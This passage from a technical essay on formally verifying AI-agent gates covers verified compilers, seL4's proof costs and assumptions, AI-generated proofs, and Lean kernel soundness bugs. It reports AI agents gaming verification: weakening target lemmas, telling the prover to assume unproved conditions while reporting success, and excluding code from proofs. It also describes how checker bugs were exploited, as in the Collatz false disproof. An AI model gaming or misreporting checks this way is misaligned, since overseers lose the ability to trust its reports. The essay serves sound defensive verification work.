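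The second part is a compiler from ML to machine code. Its developers proved once, for all source programs, that the machine code behaves exactly as the source does, except that it may run out of memory and stop early. According to Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, users can also run the compiler inside HOL4, which produces a theorem of the form

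compile program = machine_code

where *machine_code* is a specific list of bytes. Putting everything together gives a theorem about those bytes that doesn't mention the compiler at all. The developers even ran the compiler on itself this way and obtained a verified binary of it. They later used similar methods to build Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

The exception for running out of memory does not weaken the log theorem, because a gate that stops early makes no more writes and leaves the log as it was. But a theorem that the gate answers every request would not carry over to the compiled code unless the engineer also proved a limit on the program's memory use, which CakeML now lets engineers do.

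Myreen also describes a small processor called Silver, which the project verified along with a minimal file system. For programs running on Silver, the theorem extends from the specification down to the processor's design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Nobody has a comparable proof for the processor in an ordinary server.

Kumar, Mullen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Software Verification with ITPs Should Use Binary Code Extraction* that users of other proof assistants should adopt this approach too. They point out that these systems insist on logical inference for every result but then generate code by a method that nobody has proved correct. Gate authors don't necessarily have to write in ML. CakeML's publication list includes 2026 papers on verified compilers for Dafny and Scheme.

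### s2n-bignum: proofs about hand-written machine code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes a third approach for cryptography, where specialists write the machine code by hand for speed, leaving no compiler to verify. Its library s2n-bignum does arithmetic on very large integers. According to the s2n-bignum documentation, every routine has a HOL Light proof that its result is mathematically correct, based on a formal model of the processor.

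Theorems about machine code state what is true before and after it runs. Myreen's lecture gives one for a single ARM instruction that adds register 0 to itself:

{R0 x ∗ PC p}   p : E0800000   {R0 (x + x) ∗ PC (p + 4)}

If register 0 holds x and the processor executes the instruction E0800000 at address p, then register 0 will hold x + x and the processor will move on to address p + 4. The addition is on 32-bit words, so the sum wraps around if x is large enough. To verify a whole routine, an engineer combines many theorems like this one and then shows that the final memory contents represent the right integer.

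In slides from 2024, AWS says it turned to proof after a bug in a rarely used path of some cryptographic code. The bug caused very few errors, but AWS was handling 50 million connection requests per second, and customers noticed. HOL Light now reads the compiled object file, and the proofs run automatically in AWS's development process. The method also works for larger routines. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes the library's largest proof so far, for an encryption routine with many paths that depend on the length of the input.

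### Choosing a route

CakeML is probably the best fit for the gate, whose decision is a comparison between two files and so is easy to write as a logical function. The generated code needs a garbage collector, which may pause the program at awkward moments. That is one reason Klein and colleagues didn't ship their Haskell prototype as the kernel. Such pauses matter little in a gate that already waits seconds for a language model to choose its next action.

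Code that opens and writes files is harder to prove correct than code that compares them, because functions in logic have no side effects. CakeML has a file system model for proofs about such programs, but the engineer still has to check that the model matches the owner's machine. The log specification depended on the same assumption about path lookup.

Refinement from C makes sense when the code must be fast, needs direct control of memory, or already exists in C. Proving hand-written machine code correct is practical for short routines that run extremely often. The approaches can also be combined. Myreen reports that other researchers have used CakeML to generate filters and monitors to run on seL4, which is close to what the log example needs.

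### What the seL4 proof cost

Klein and colleagues report that the proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. About 9 of these went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 were specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, gives a total of 25 person-years, which includes designing and writing the kernel. The group also says that the proof left out the boot code and so covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. The proof, completed before AI systems could write such proofs, came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, or more than 20 lines for every line of C.

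Most of the effort went into invariants. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, 80% of which was spent establishing them. The step from the executable specification to C took less than 3 person-years. The team proved over 150 invariants. Some are as simple as "every link in this list has a matching link back". Others connect distant parts of the kernel. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

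The *names* clause in the log proof is a very small invariant, and it is easy to prove because there are only two kinds of request and neither changes a name. In seL4, every kernel call must preserve every invariant, so the work grows faster than the code. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. Splitting a system into independent modules would help, but the parts of a microkernel depend too heavily on one another. A gate, however, can stay small by leaving everything else to other programs.

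### What the seL4 proofs assume

The team lists its assumptions publicly. The table follows seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the 2009 paper.

| Assumption | What it covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | gcc translates the C correctly | No longer needed on platforms with binary verification |
| Assembly code | Entering and leaving the kernel, direct hardware access | Still needed, for about 340 lines on ARM |
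| Boot code | About 1,200 lines that put the kernel into a consistent initial state | Still needed; the team proved the design of an earlier version |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly | Still needed |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | No device other than the processor overwrites the kernel | Still needed |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model predicts | Still needed |
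| Side channels | The model includes every way for information to leak (confidentiality only) | Known to be false for timing |

DMA is especially relevant to agents because the graphics processors that run language models use it. Many devices use DMA to write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel. A developer on the seL4 mailing list explains that the kernel cannot in general prevent this, so whoever builds the system has to check for it. Some machines have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but the verified configurations don't cover its use. An owner who wants to rely on seL4's proofs should therefore probably run the model on a different machine from the gate.

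The guarantees also depend on the platform. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of proofs for only one board, which has an older 32-bit ARM processor. The gate would need one proof in this set, that the system starts with the capabilities its developer specified. For 64-bit Intel processors, the page lists only functional correctness, not the proof that programs can't modify each other's data. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a proof of binary correctness for RISC-V, but the page doesn't list it. As of March 2026, all the proofs applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core.

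The project's record suggests that the assumptions deserve more worry than the proofs. seL4's developers report no functional defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. Sewell and colleagues cite a study with similar results for compilers. It found 325 new defects in 11 C compilers, and the five in CompCert were all in a part that its developers hadn't verified.

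### The cost of changing verified code

When verified code changes, someone has to repair the proof, and the size of the change is a poor predictor of the effort required. Klein and colleagues report several cases from seL4's development. Local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that ran a short sequence of existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work. A much smaller change added a new kind of capability that the kernel creates on the fly and deletes after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

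The same thing happens on a small scale if the engineer adds *Rename* to the log model. The definition takes one line, but it makes the first half of the invariant false. The engineer has to weaken that half to the claim that "audit.log" still leads to the same file. The gate must also refuse any rename in which either path leads to the log. Both theorems then need new proofs, though the owner's requirement hasn't changed.

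The seL4 team has long kept up with such changes. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes almost a decade of them, and the proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. Verified code has no implementation bugs to fix, which spares the team one common kind of change. Still, a developer on the seL4 mailing list calls predicting how much work re-proof will take "a bit of a black art".

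This is a good reason to put as little as possible in an agent's gate and to keep the gate stable. The policy is the part that changes most often, but the owner can retrain or replace the language model without changing the proof.

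## Having AI write the proofs

seL4's proof took 20 person-years, which almost no other program could justify. Much of that work went into finding proofs, which Isabelle could then check automatically. Language models can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and it is safe to let them try because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

### The loop between agent and checker

An agent reads the theorem and the surrounding files, then writes a proof. The proof assistant runs the proof and, if a step fails, returns that step, an error message and the unproved goal. The agent revises the proof and tries again.

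Suppose an agent has proved *step_log*, the theorem that a single step preserves the log and the names. It now has to prove that the log's file keeps its contents for any number of steps. It tries induction with the obvious hypothesis and gets stuck here:

```
assumption:  data (run policy s n) (names s "audit.log")
               = data s (names s "audit.log")
to prove:    data (step policy (run policy s n)) (names s "audit.log")
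               = data s (names s "audit.log")
```

Here *step_log* applies to the file that "audit.log" leads to after n steps, but the goal is about the file it led to at the start. The agent can work out from this mismatch that it needs the stronger hypothesis in *run_log*, which adds that names never change.

Language models often invent things, but an invented proof step is as harmless as a faulty tactic, since neither can get a false theorem past the kernel. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove a theorem from seL4. It states that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist). The human proof has three steps. The models cited lemmas that don't exist, such as *hoare_seq_ext*, and Isabelle rejected their proofs. They still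 had no correct proof after several rounds of error messages, but the failed attempts wasted only some computing time. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses for language models.

A proof checker ignores English explanations of a proof, so they can be wrong even when it accepts the proof. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain each step of its Isabelle proofs in English. They reviewed the explanations for 670 steps from proofs that Isabelle had accepted and found that 94 were wrong or irrelevant. Most of these concerned the command *done*, which only ends a proof.

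A wrong theorem statement is much more dangerous than a wrong proof step. If an agent changes "the log's contents stay the same" to "the log's length stays the same", the kernel will accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) warn in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that an agent that can edit files can pass the check by dropping or weakening the lemma it was asked to prove. Their system, Aria, therefore checks after every turn that the target lemmas are still there and unchanged. It also blocks placeholder proofs and new axioms.

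### Results on seL4's Isabelle proofs

Three studies from 2026 tested language models on seL4's existing theorems by withholding the human proofs and having the models look for new ones.

Zhang et al. had their model write each proof in one go, without seeing any errors from Isabelle, and allowed up to 256 attempts. He et al. built proofs one step at a time. At each point their model suggested 128 possible next steps, Isabelle ran them, and the software continued from the most promising results. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo et al., 2026) also searched step by step, but gave the model fragments of older proofs in which the goals had changed in a similar way.

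| Study | Model | Theorems proved | Results on harder theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with extra training on seL4 | 341 of 660 (51.7%) | 13 of 46 about refinement to C |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, with extra training on seL4 | 2,167 (77.6%) | About 20% of the 393 with human proofs longer than 10 lines |
| Ahn and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without extra training | 120 of 223 (53.8%) | 7 of 23 at the hardest level |

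The studies used different theorems, so their overall percentages are weak evidence of which method is best. The percentages also overstate the systems' ability, because many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. The 341 proofs that Zhang and colleagues' model found average about two steps each. The system built by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of the theorems, but the human proofs of those theorems make up only 36.2% of the proof lines. Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to outside solvers, proved 40.3% of the same theorems by itself.

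Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. Someone verifying a new program has no finished proof to take these definitions and lemmas from.

Feedback from the checker seems to matter more than repeated attempts. Ahn and colleagues tested an earlier method that repeatedly asks the model for a whole proof. Going from 5 attempts to 30 raised its success rate on the easiest theorems from 30% to 40%. Their own search made about 30 queries per theorem and proved 77%.

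The checker's other tools can also fix or rule out bad steps early. When a step in He and colleagues' search cited a lemma that didn't exist, the software tried real lemmas with similar names. It also ran two counterexample finders on each new goal to avoid trying to prove false ones. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to goals the search had already reached, and about half of the rest led to goals with counterexamples. The search found 58.4% of its successful proofs within 10 minutes, but a few took so long that the average was 139 minutes.

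All the models in the table are small enough to run on a company's own hardware. Ahn and colleagues also tried two larger but old models, and GPT-3.5-turbo did better than its successor GPT-4.1. They suspect their detailed instructions hindered the stronger model. The three studies are therefore a poor guide to what the best current agents could do with seL4.

### Whole libraries in Rocq and Lean

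Kan and colleagues' system, Aria, leaves the choice of strategy entirely to the agent. It gives one lemma at a time to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. After each rejection, Aria returns the failing step and open goal to the agent, which can retry up to 30 times. They tested Aria mainly on Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and cut off the agent's access to the internet and the project's history.

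Aria proved every lemma, 79.2% of them on the first attempt and none with more than 28 retries. The run used about 380 hours of model time, and people only had to start it. Earlier automatic systems for Rocq had proved between 12% and 48% of their test theorems. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard library and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier language-model systems had proved barely one in eight.

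Claude may well have seen Iris's public proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, taken from an unfinished Lean version of Iris. Aria proved all of these too, though Rocq proofs of much the same mathematics already existed.

The choice of model matters most for long proofs. The open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas with short proofs, as Opus did, but took about seven times as long. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often failed when a proof ran past 50 lines, while Opus wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. The small models in He et al. also struggled with long proofs, so a stronger model would probably do much better on seL4.

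Still, Aria had a big advantage because people had already spent more than a decade choosing Iris's definitions and dividing its theory into manageable lemmas. Much of the work in seL4 was establishing invariants, and an agent that receives finished lemmas has few invariants left to discover. Lemma size also matters. Aria's success rate on the first attempt was 90.3% in the Lean version, which states its part of the theory as 72 small lemmas, and 75.5% in the Rocq version, which has 49 larger ones.

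*Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) describes a project to prove type soundness in Lean for System Capless, a formal system for programming languages. Type soundness means, roughly, that a program the type checker accepts can't fail in the ways the types are meant to prevent. The researchers supplied the definitions, theorems and proof strategies, and the agents did the mechanical work. The result was over 14,000 lines long. The agents completed 87% of 189 tasks, and 16% of the tasks required human intervention. Xu and Odersky found the agents capable at routine proof work but weak at creative reasoning.

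### Proofs about compiled programs

The proofs in Iris and System Capless are about theories of programs. Two larger projects in late 2026 produced proofs about compiled code.

In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. As RBC-Ukraine reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. They are about RISC-V assembly code, so they don't depend on the compiler that produced it.

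Claude found bugs, fixed them and proved the repaired code correct. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Fuzz testing had missed such bugs for years.

The property is narrow, however. An image decoder that returns the wrong picture without crashing satisfies it, and so does a gate that lets the policy erase the log. The proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs (those with their libraries built in) in a model of Linux. The fuzz tests determined what to prove, so people didn't have to write a new specification for each library. This made the work possible on such a scale, but it also limits what the theorems guarantee.

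Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, presented in November, covered far less code but proved more about it. It was applied to libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, and the proof covers the protocol's opening key exchange and the procedure that keeps changing the keys during a conversation. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and recovery after certain compromises. For example, if an attacker briefly gains access to a phone, messages from before and after the intrusion should stay protected.

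DeepMind's agents proved this for the compiled code on 64-bit ARM processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof's two main parts are about 1.2 million lines of Lean that deal with the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million that connect it to the individual machine instructions. The seL4 proofs have a similar structure, with properties proved about an abstract description and a refinement proof connecting that description to the binary.

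The work took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents wrote the proofs, audited them and marked 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, which is still a lot to read.

The researchers also put two old bugs back into copies of the code, and AlphaProof Code proved both altered versions insecure. This was partly a test of the specification, since AlphaProof Code could not have proved a version insecure if the specification were too weak to exclude its bug.

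The theorem assumes that about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description are correct and that the low-level cryptographic routines meet their contracts. It doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project and that Google hasn't disclosed the cost. The four weeks therefore don't show how long the same job would take, or what it would cost, for a protocol that nobody had studied formally.

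### Defects that escaped the proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes in unusual detail what went wrong in a project where coding agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software. The code is written in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification, and includes encryption routines, a secure messaging client and a prototype of SSH, the standard protocol for remote login.

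Unlike the HOL systems, SPARK uses a tool called GNATprove, which turns the program and its specifications into logical conditions and sends them to automatic solvers. There is usually no proof script to write, but users have to trust the solvers, because no small kernel rechecks their reasoning. GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 conditions in the collection. Two were too hard for the solvers, so the agent proved them in Isabelle/HOL.

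Yet the software contained defects. In FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers, the agent always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. In SSH, each session key comes from hashing several items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. When Philipp tested the code with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed.

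No proof could have caught either mistake, because nobody had specified the relevant property. GNATprove had shown only that certain errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds array reads, couldn't occur in either program. Published test cases for the larger versions exposed the FrodoKEM mistake. A specification of the key derivation would have exposed the SSH mistake, unless the agent had repeated the mistake in the specification.

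Code can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. A proof that the answer is right doesn't detect these timing leaks. Philipp used separate testing tools for them, which can find leaks but can't prove that none remain.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some conditions for another encryption scheme, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp then prohibited this in his instructions, and the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. He couldn't ban all exclusions because some code, such as code for network access, legitimately needs them, so a person has to review each one.

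### Cost and speed

Writing proofs has become cheap for code with a clear specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, though this varies widely between algorithms and models. Agents in that project wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. At the same rate, verifying a program the size of seL4 would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. A kernel would probably cost more per line, though, because its parts depend on one another much more than cryptographic routines do.

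Philipp reports about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees for three programs, including FrodoKEM and SSH. FrodoKEM took about six of those hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that supervising the AI took 20 to 40 times less work than writing the program and proof by hand, but he calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case. The comparison also concerns a proof that certain errors can't occur, which is much easier than proving that the scheme computes the right result.

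Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a smaller speed-up for a harder kind of proof. The proof concerned the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker controls how programs use references to data. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

Agents can save money by spending less effort on easy goals. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that most goals in a program proof are routine, while a few require a new idea, such as the right invariant. Their system sends easy goals to automation that makes no model calls and saves expensive reasoning for the rest. With the strongest model they tested, it cost up to 30.9% less than the best competing system. It solved every problem in two benchmarks, but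 only 60.5% of those in Vero, whose tasks come from whole code repositories.

Mathematics shows how far the loop can go when the statement isn't in doubt. In August 2026, Claude began a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which HOL Light's arithmetic command could not prove. It finished in eleven days, and the proof uses 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. The theorem fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on what it says for centuries, whereas few programs have a specification that short and undisputed.

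Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification much cheaper and bring it into the mainstream. A year later, he looks right about the cost, but it is too early to tell whether verification will become mainstream. The projects above come from AI companies, universities and specialists in security or verification. Most concern code that already had a published standard, or a narrow property such as not crashing. A company's billing system rarely has a published standard, and a proof that it never crashes wouldn't show that the bills are right.

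### What still takes people's time

People still have to decide what the code should do, and knowing this is useful even without a formal proof. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs by having it try to argue informally that the code was correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

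Models can draft formal statements as well as proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude wrote the theorem statements and main definitions for a new protocol at the cryptography company Succinct. But someone then has to read them closely enough to notice a swapped field or a missing condition. This review takes an afternoon for a ten-line gate, but it requires a team of experts for the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proof.

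The statements also have to match the software that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that someone has to check the Lean statements by hand, and that the team provides a visual browser to help.

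In the log example, a current agent could probably prove both theorems without help. But the owner, or someone the owner trusts, still has to check the assumption about path lookup and decide whether the agent may rename files.

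## Checking the proof checker and what surrounds it

An owner who accepts an agent's proof of *run_log* relies on HOL4 to reject false theorems. HOL4 could accept one if its logic is inconsistent, its kernel has a bug, or the software around the kernel misbehaves. People rarely hit such flaws by accident, because someone proving a true theorem has little reason to give the checker strange inputs. An agent is much more likely to find them if it makes thousands of attempts and its training rewards any proof that passes.

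### HOL Light's logic

Soundness bugs in the HOL family have been rare, but one is enough to prove anything. Harrison reports that older versions of HOL sometimes failed to rename variables when they should have. In HOL, two variables with the same name are different variables if their types differ. Let α stand for any type, and take the function λx:bool. x:α. It ignores its argument and returns the other x, the one of type α. A kernel that forgets to rename would allow this:

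```
1.  ⊢ (λx:bool. x:α) true = x:α          the function ignores its argument
2.  ⊢ (λx:bool. x:bool) true = x:bool    replace α with bool
3.  ⊢ true = x                           apply the function
4.  ⊢ true = false                       replace x with false
```

The mistake is in line 2. Once both variables have type *bool*, they are the same variable, so the function now returns its argument. A correct kernel first renames the argument to x′, so line 3 becomes the harmless ⊢ x = x.

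HOL Light's own renaming code is intricate. It attempts the replacement, raises an error if two variables collide, then picks a new name and tries again. Harrison wanted to be sure that it was right, so he wrote a model of the kernel inside HOL Light and gave the logic a meaning in terms of sets. Each type stands for a set, and each expression stands for a member of one. He then proved the soundness theorem:

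∀asms p. asms ⊢ p ⇒ asms ⊨ p

Here asms ⊢ p means that the kernel's rules can derive p from the assumptions asms, and asms ⊨ p means that p is true in every interpretation that makes those assumptions true. The proof goes through the ten rules one at a time. Consistency follows if at least one interpretation exists, because "false" isn't true in any interpretation and so can't be proved.

By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. HOL has an axiom of infinity, which states that a basic type called *ind* has infinitely many members. The type *ind → bool* is larger than *ind*, *(ind → bool) → bool* is larger again, and so on forever. An interpretation needs a set big enough to hold all of these, and HOL can't prove that one exists. Harrison therefore proved two results close to a consistency proof of HOL in HOL. For the first, he added an axiom that supplies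 a big enough set, which ordinary set theory already provides. For the second, he removed the axiom of infinity from the logic under study. Then *ind* can have a single member, and *bool* has two. If A has m members and B has n, there are nᵐ functions from A to B, so every type is finite and they all fit inside one infinite set.

The four-line derivation above never uses the axiom of infinity, and according to Harrison the same is true of almost all the implementation bugs ever found in HOL provers. A proof that HOL without infinity is consistent therefore rules them out just as well as the result a sceptic might want instead of these two.

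There is also a risk that HOL Light accepted Harrison's proof only because of a bug. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed would first show up in this proof. HOL Light can export its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to recheck, and Isabelle's internals are quite different.

Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions. It also treated OCaml programs as mathematical functions, which hid a real weakness that he knew about. OCaml strings were mutable at the time, so a program could in principle change the name of a constant inside a theorem that the kernel had already accepted.

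### Definitions and the kernel's code

Definitions can also break a logic. Early versions of HOL allowed a definition like this one:

c = (∀(x:α) (y:α). x = y)

The right-hand side of the definition of c means "type α has at most one member", but c is a plain truth value whose type doesn't mention α. Since c is true when α has one member and false when α is *bool*, true equals false. The repair was to require that every type variable on the right also appear in the constant's type.

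Kumar and colleagues used HOL4 to extend Harrison's work to definitions. They proved that each inference rule leads from true statements to true statements, and that each rule of definition preserves the existence of an interpretation. Their theorems assume, roughly, that there is a membership relation that obeys Zermelo's axioms of set theory, rather than adding axioms to HOL4. This makes it easy to see which assumptions each result depends on.

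A soundness theorem alone does not show that HOL is consistent. If HOL had no interpretations, every statement would be true in all of them, so the theorem would hold even if the logic were inconsistent. It would be vacuous, like a program theorem with contradictory assumptions. This is why HOL can prove its own rules sound without violating Gödel's theorem. To show that they had described the logic properly, Kumar and colleagues also proved that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent, as Harrison had.

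They then wrote the kernel's functions in HOL4, closely following HOL Light's OCaml code, and used Myreen and Owens's translator to generate a CakeML program from these functions. They proved that each function finishes when given valid inputs, and that any theorem it returns is true.

### Candle

A verified kernel is only part of a prover. Users enter new programs while the prover is running, and the language implementation has to compile and run them. A bug in that implementation could let a user's program tamper with a theorem after the kernel has made it. The compilers behind the usual HOL systems are also far more complicated than the kernels they protect.

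Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and its proof covers all of this. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, every theorem the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Like the log proof, this proof uses an invariant, namely that every type, expression and theorem in memory is always one the kernel could properly have produced. User programs can copy these values and pass them around, but Candle refuses to run code that tries to build them without calling the kernel. The rest of the proof shows that each kernel function preserves the invariant, and Kumar and colleagues had already done most of that.

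Any program can print text that looks like a theorem, so Candle has a separate output channel for theorems that only the kernel can use. The command *Kernel.print_thm* sends a theorem there, together with the definitions and axioms in force. By default, this channel's output appears on the same screen as all other output, so an untrusted agent's program could print a fake theorem that looks the same as a real one. Someone checking a proof from such an agent should redirect the channel, which means editing a C function and rebuilding CakeML.

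Candle's users still have to trust HOL4, which checked the proof, as well as the model of the x86-64 processor, the operating system and the C code that connects Candle to it. The theorem also still depends on the assumption about set theory. These are much safer to trust than an unverified compiler, although HOL4 itself depends on one.

### Milawa and Isabelle/HOL

Milawa, which Jared Davis built before Candle, uses a first-order logic of recursive functions that is simpler than HOL. It starts with a small checker that accepts only proofs written out in primitive steps. A user can write a more powerful checker and prove, with the current one, that everything the new checker accepts also has a primitive proof. Milawa then switches to the new checker. This doesn't make the logic stronger, because each new checker only allows shorter proofs of theorems that the first could already verify. Davis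 built a series of these checkers, ending with a prover that has substantial automation. He and Myreen later proved in HOL4 that Milawa is sound down to the machine code of the Lisp system that runs it.

Isabelle/HOL needed a separate proof because it allows overloading, where one constant has different definitions at different types. Overloading lets users declare a constant first and define it later, which can create a hidden circular definition. Suppose a user declares a truth value c, defines a type T whose members are "true" and c, and then defines c as "T has more than one member". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false, and if c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

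In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020), Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach proved in HOL4 that the logic is consistent if definitions never overlap and their dependencies never form a loop, including loops through types like this one. Their proof makes the same assumption about set theory. They followed a proof that two experts, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu, had written by hand, and found two fixable mistakes in how it treated variable names and substitution. The 2020 work didn't include a verified kernel. CakeML's code repository now contains one for this logic, but the Isabelle kernel that people use is a different program.

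### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number n if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing it with 3n + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's disproof was wrong, even though the file contained no placeholder proofs and both Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda accepted it.

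skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpts the Lean team's explanation. The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. Such types can be nested, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its values actually used, that parameter vanished from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An expression that made no sense could therefore slip through and lead to a proof of "false".

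Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression. Kumar's proof bypassed the front end with metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file run its own programs while Lean checks the file. One such program passed the declaration directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix an hour after receiving the report.

nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but it had a bug of its own. It didn't verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this a week earlier, and the current version was already fixed, but the Collatz proof passed the older one. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, the proof used an expression built to get past the old nanoda. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but can't exclude the possibility that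 the AI model had seen Chen's report.

To pass both checkers, the proof had to exploit an unrelated bug in each, which is evidence that independent checkers help. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. Although it is written in a different language, it was hardly an independent check for this bug, because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official code.

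*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. The question in its title is still fair, because HOL kernels have no rules for inductive types. Code outside the kernel builds these types from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks each step, so a similar oversight in that code would have caused an error message rather than a false theorem. The Lean team attributes its bug to the implementation, not to Lean's theory. That distinction would be easier to apply if Lean had a complete written specification of its logic, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* objects that in practice the logic is whatever the kernel accepts.

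### Other false proofs in Lean

Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in the release notes from Lean (2026) for 22 July. It was less serious than the Collatz bug because an attacker's program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and a program in that position already has cruder ways to fake a result.

For this reason, the Lean team recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator runs the submitted file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, without any metaprograms. It then checks this data in a separate process and compares the theorem with a statement the user wrote. As Lean (2026) acknowledges, this would have stopped Hulin's exploit but not the Collatz one, where the exported proof itself was the problem. The notes for a later Lean release make the same distinction and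 also recommend using an external checker such as nanoda.

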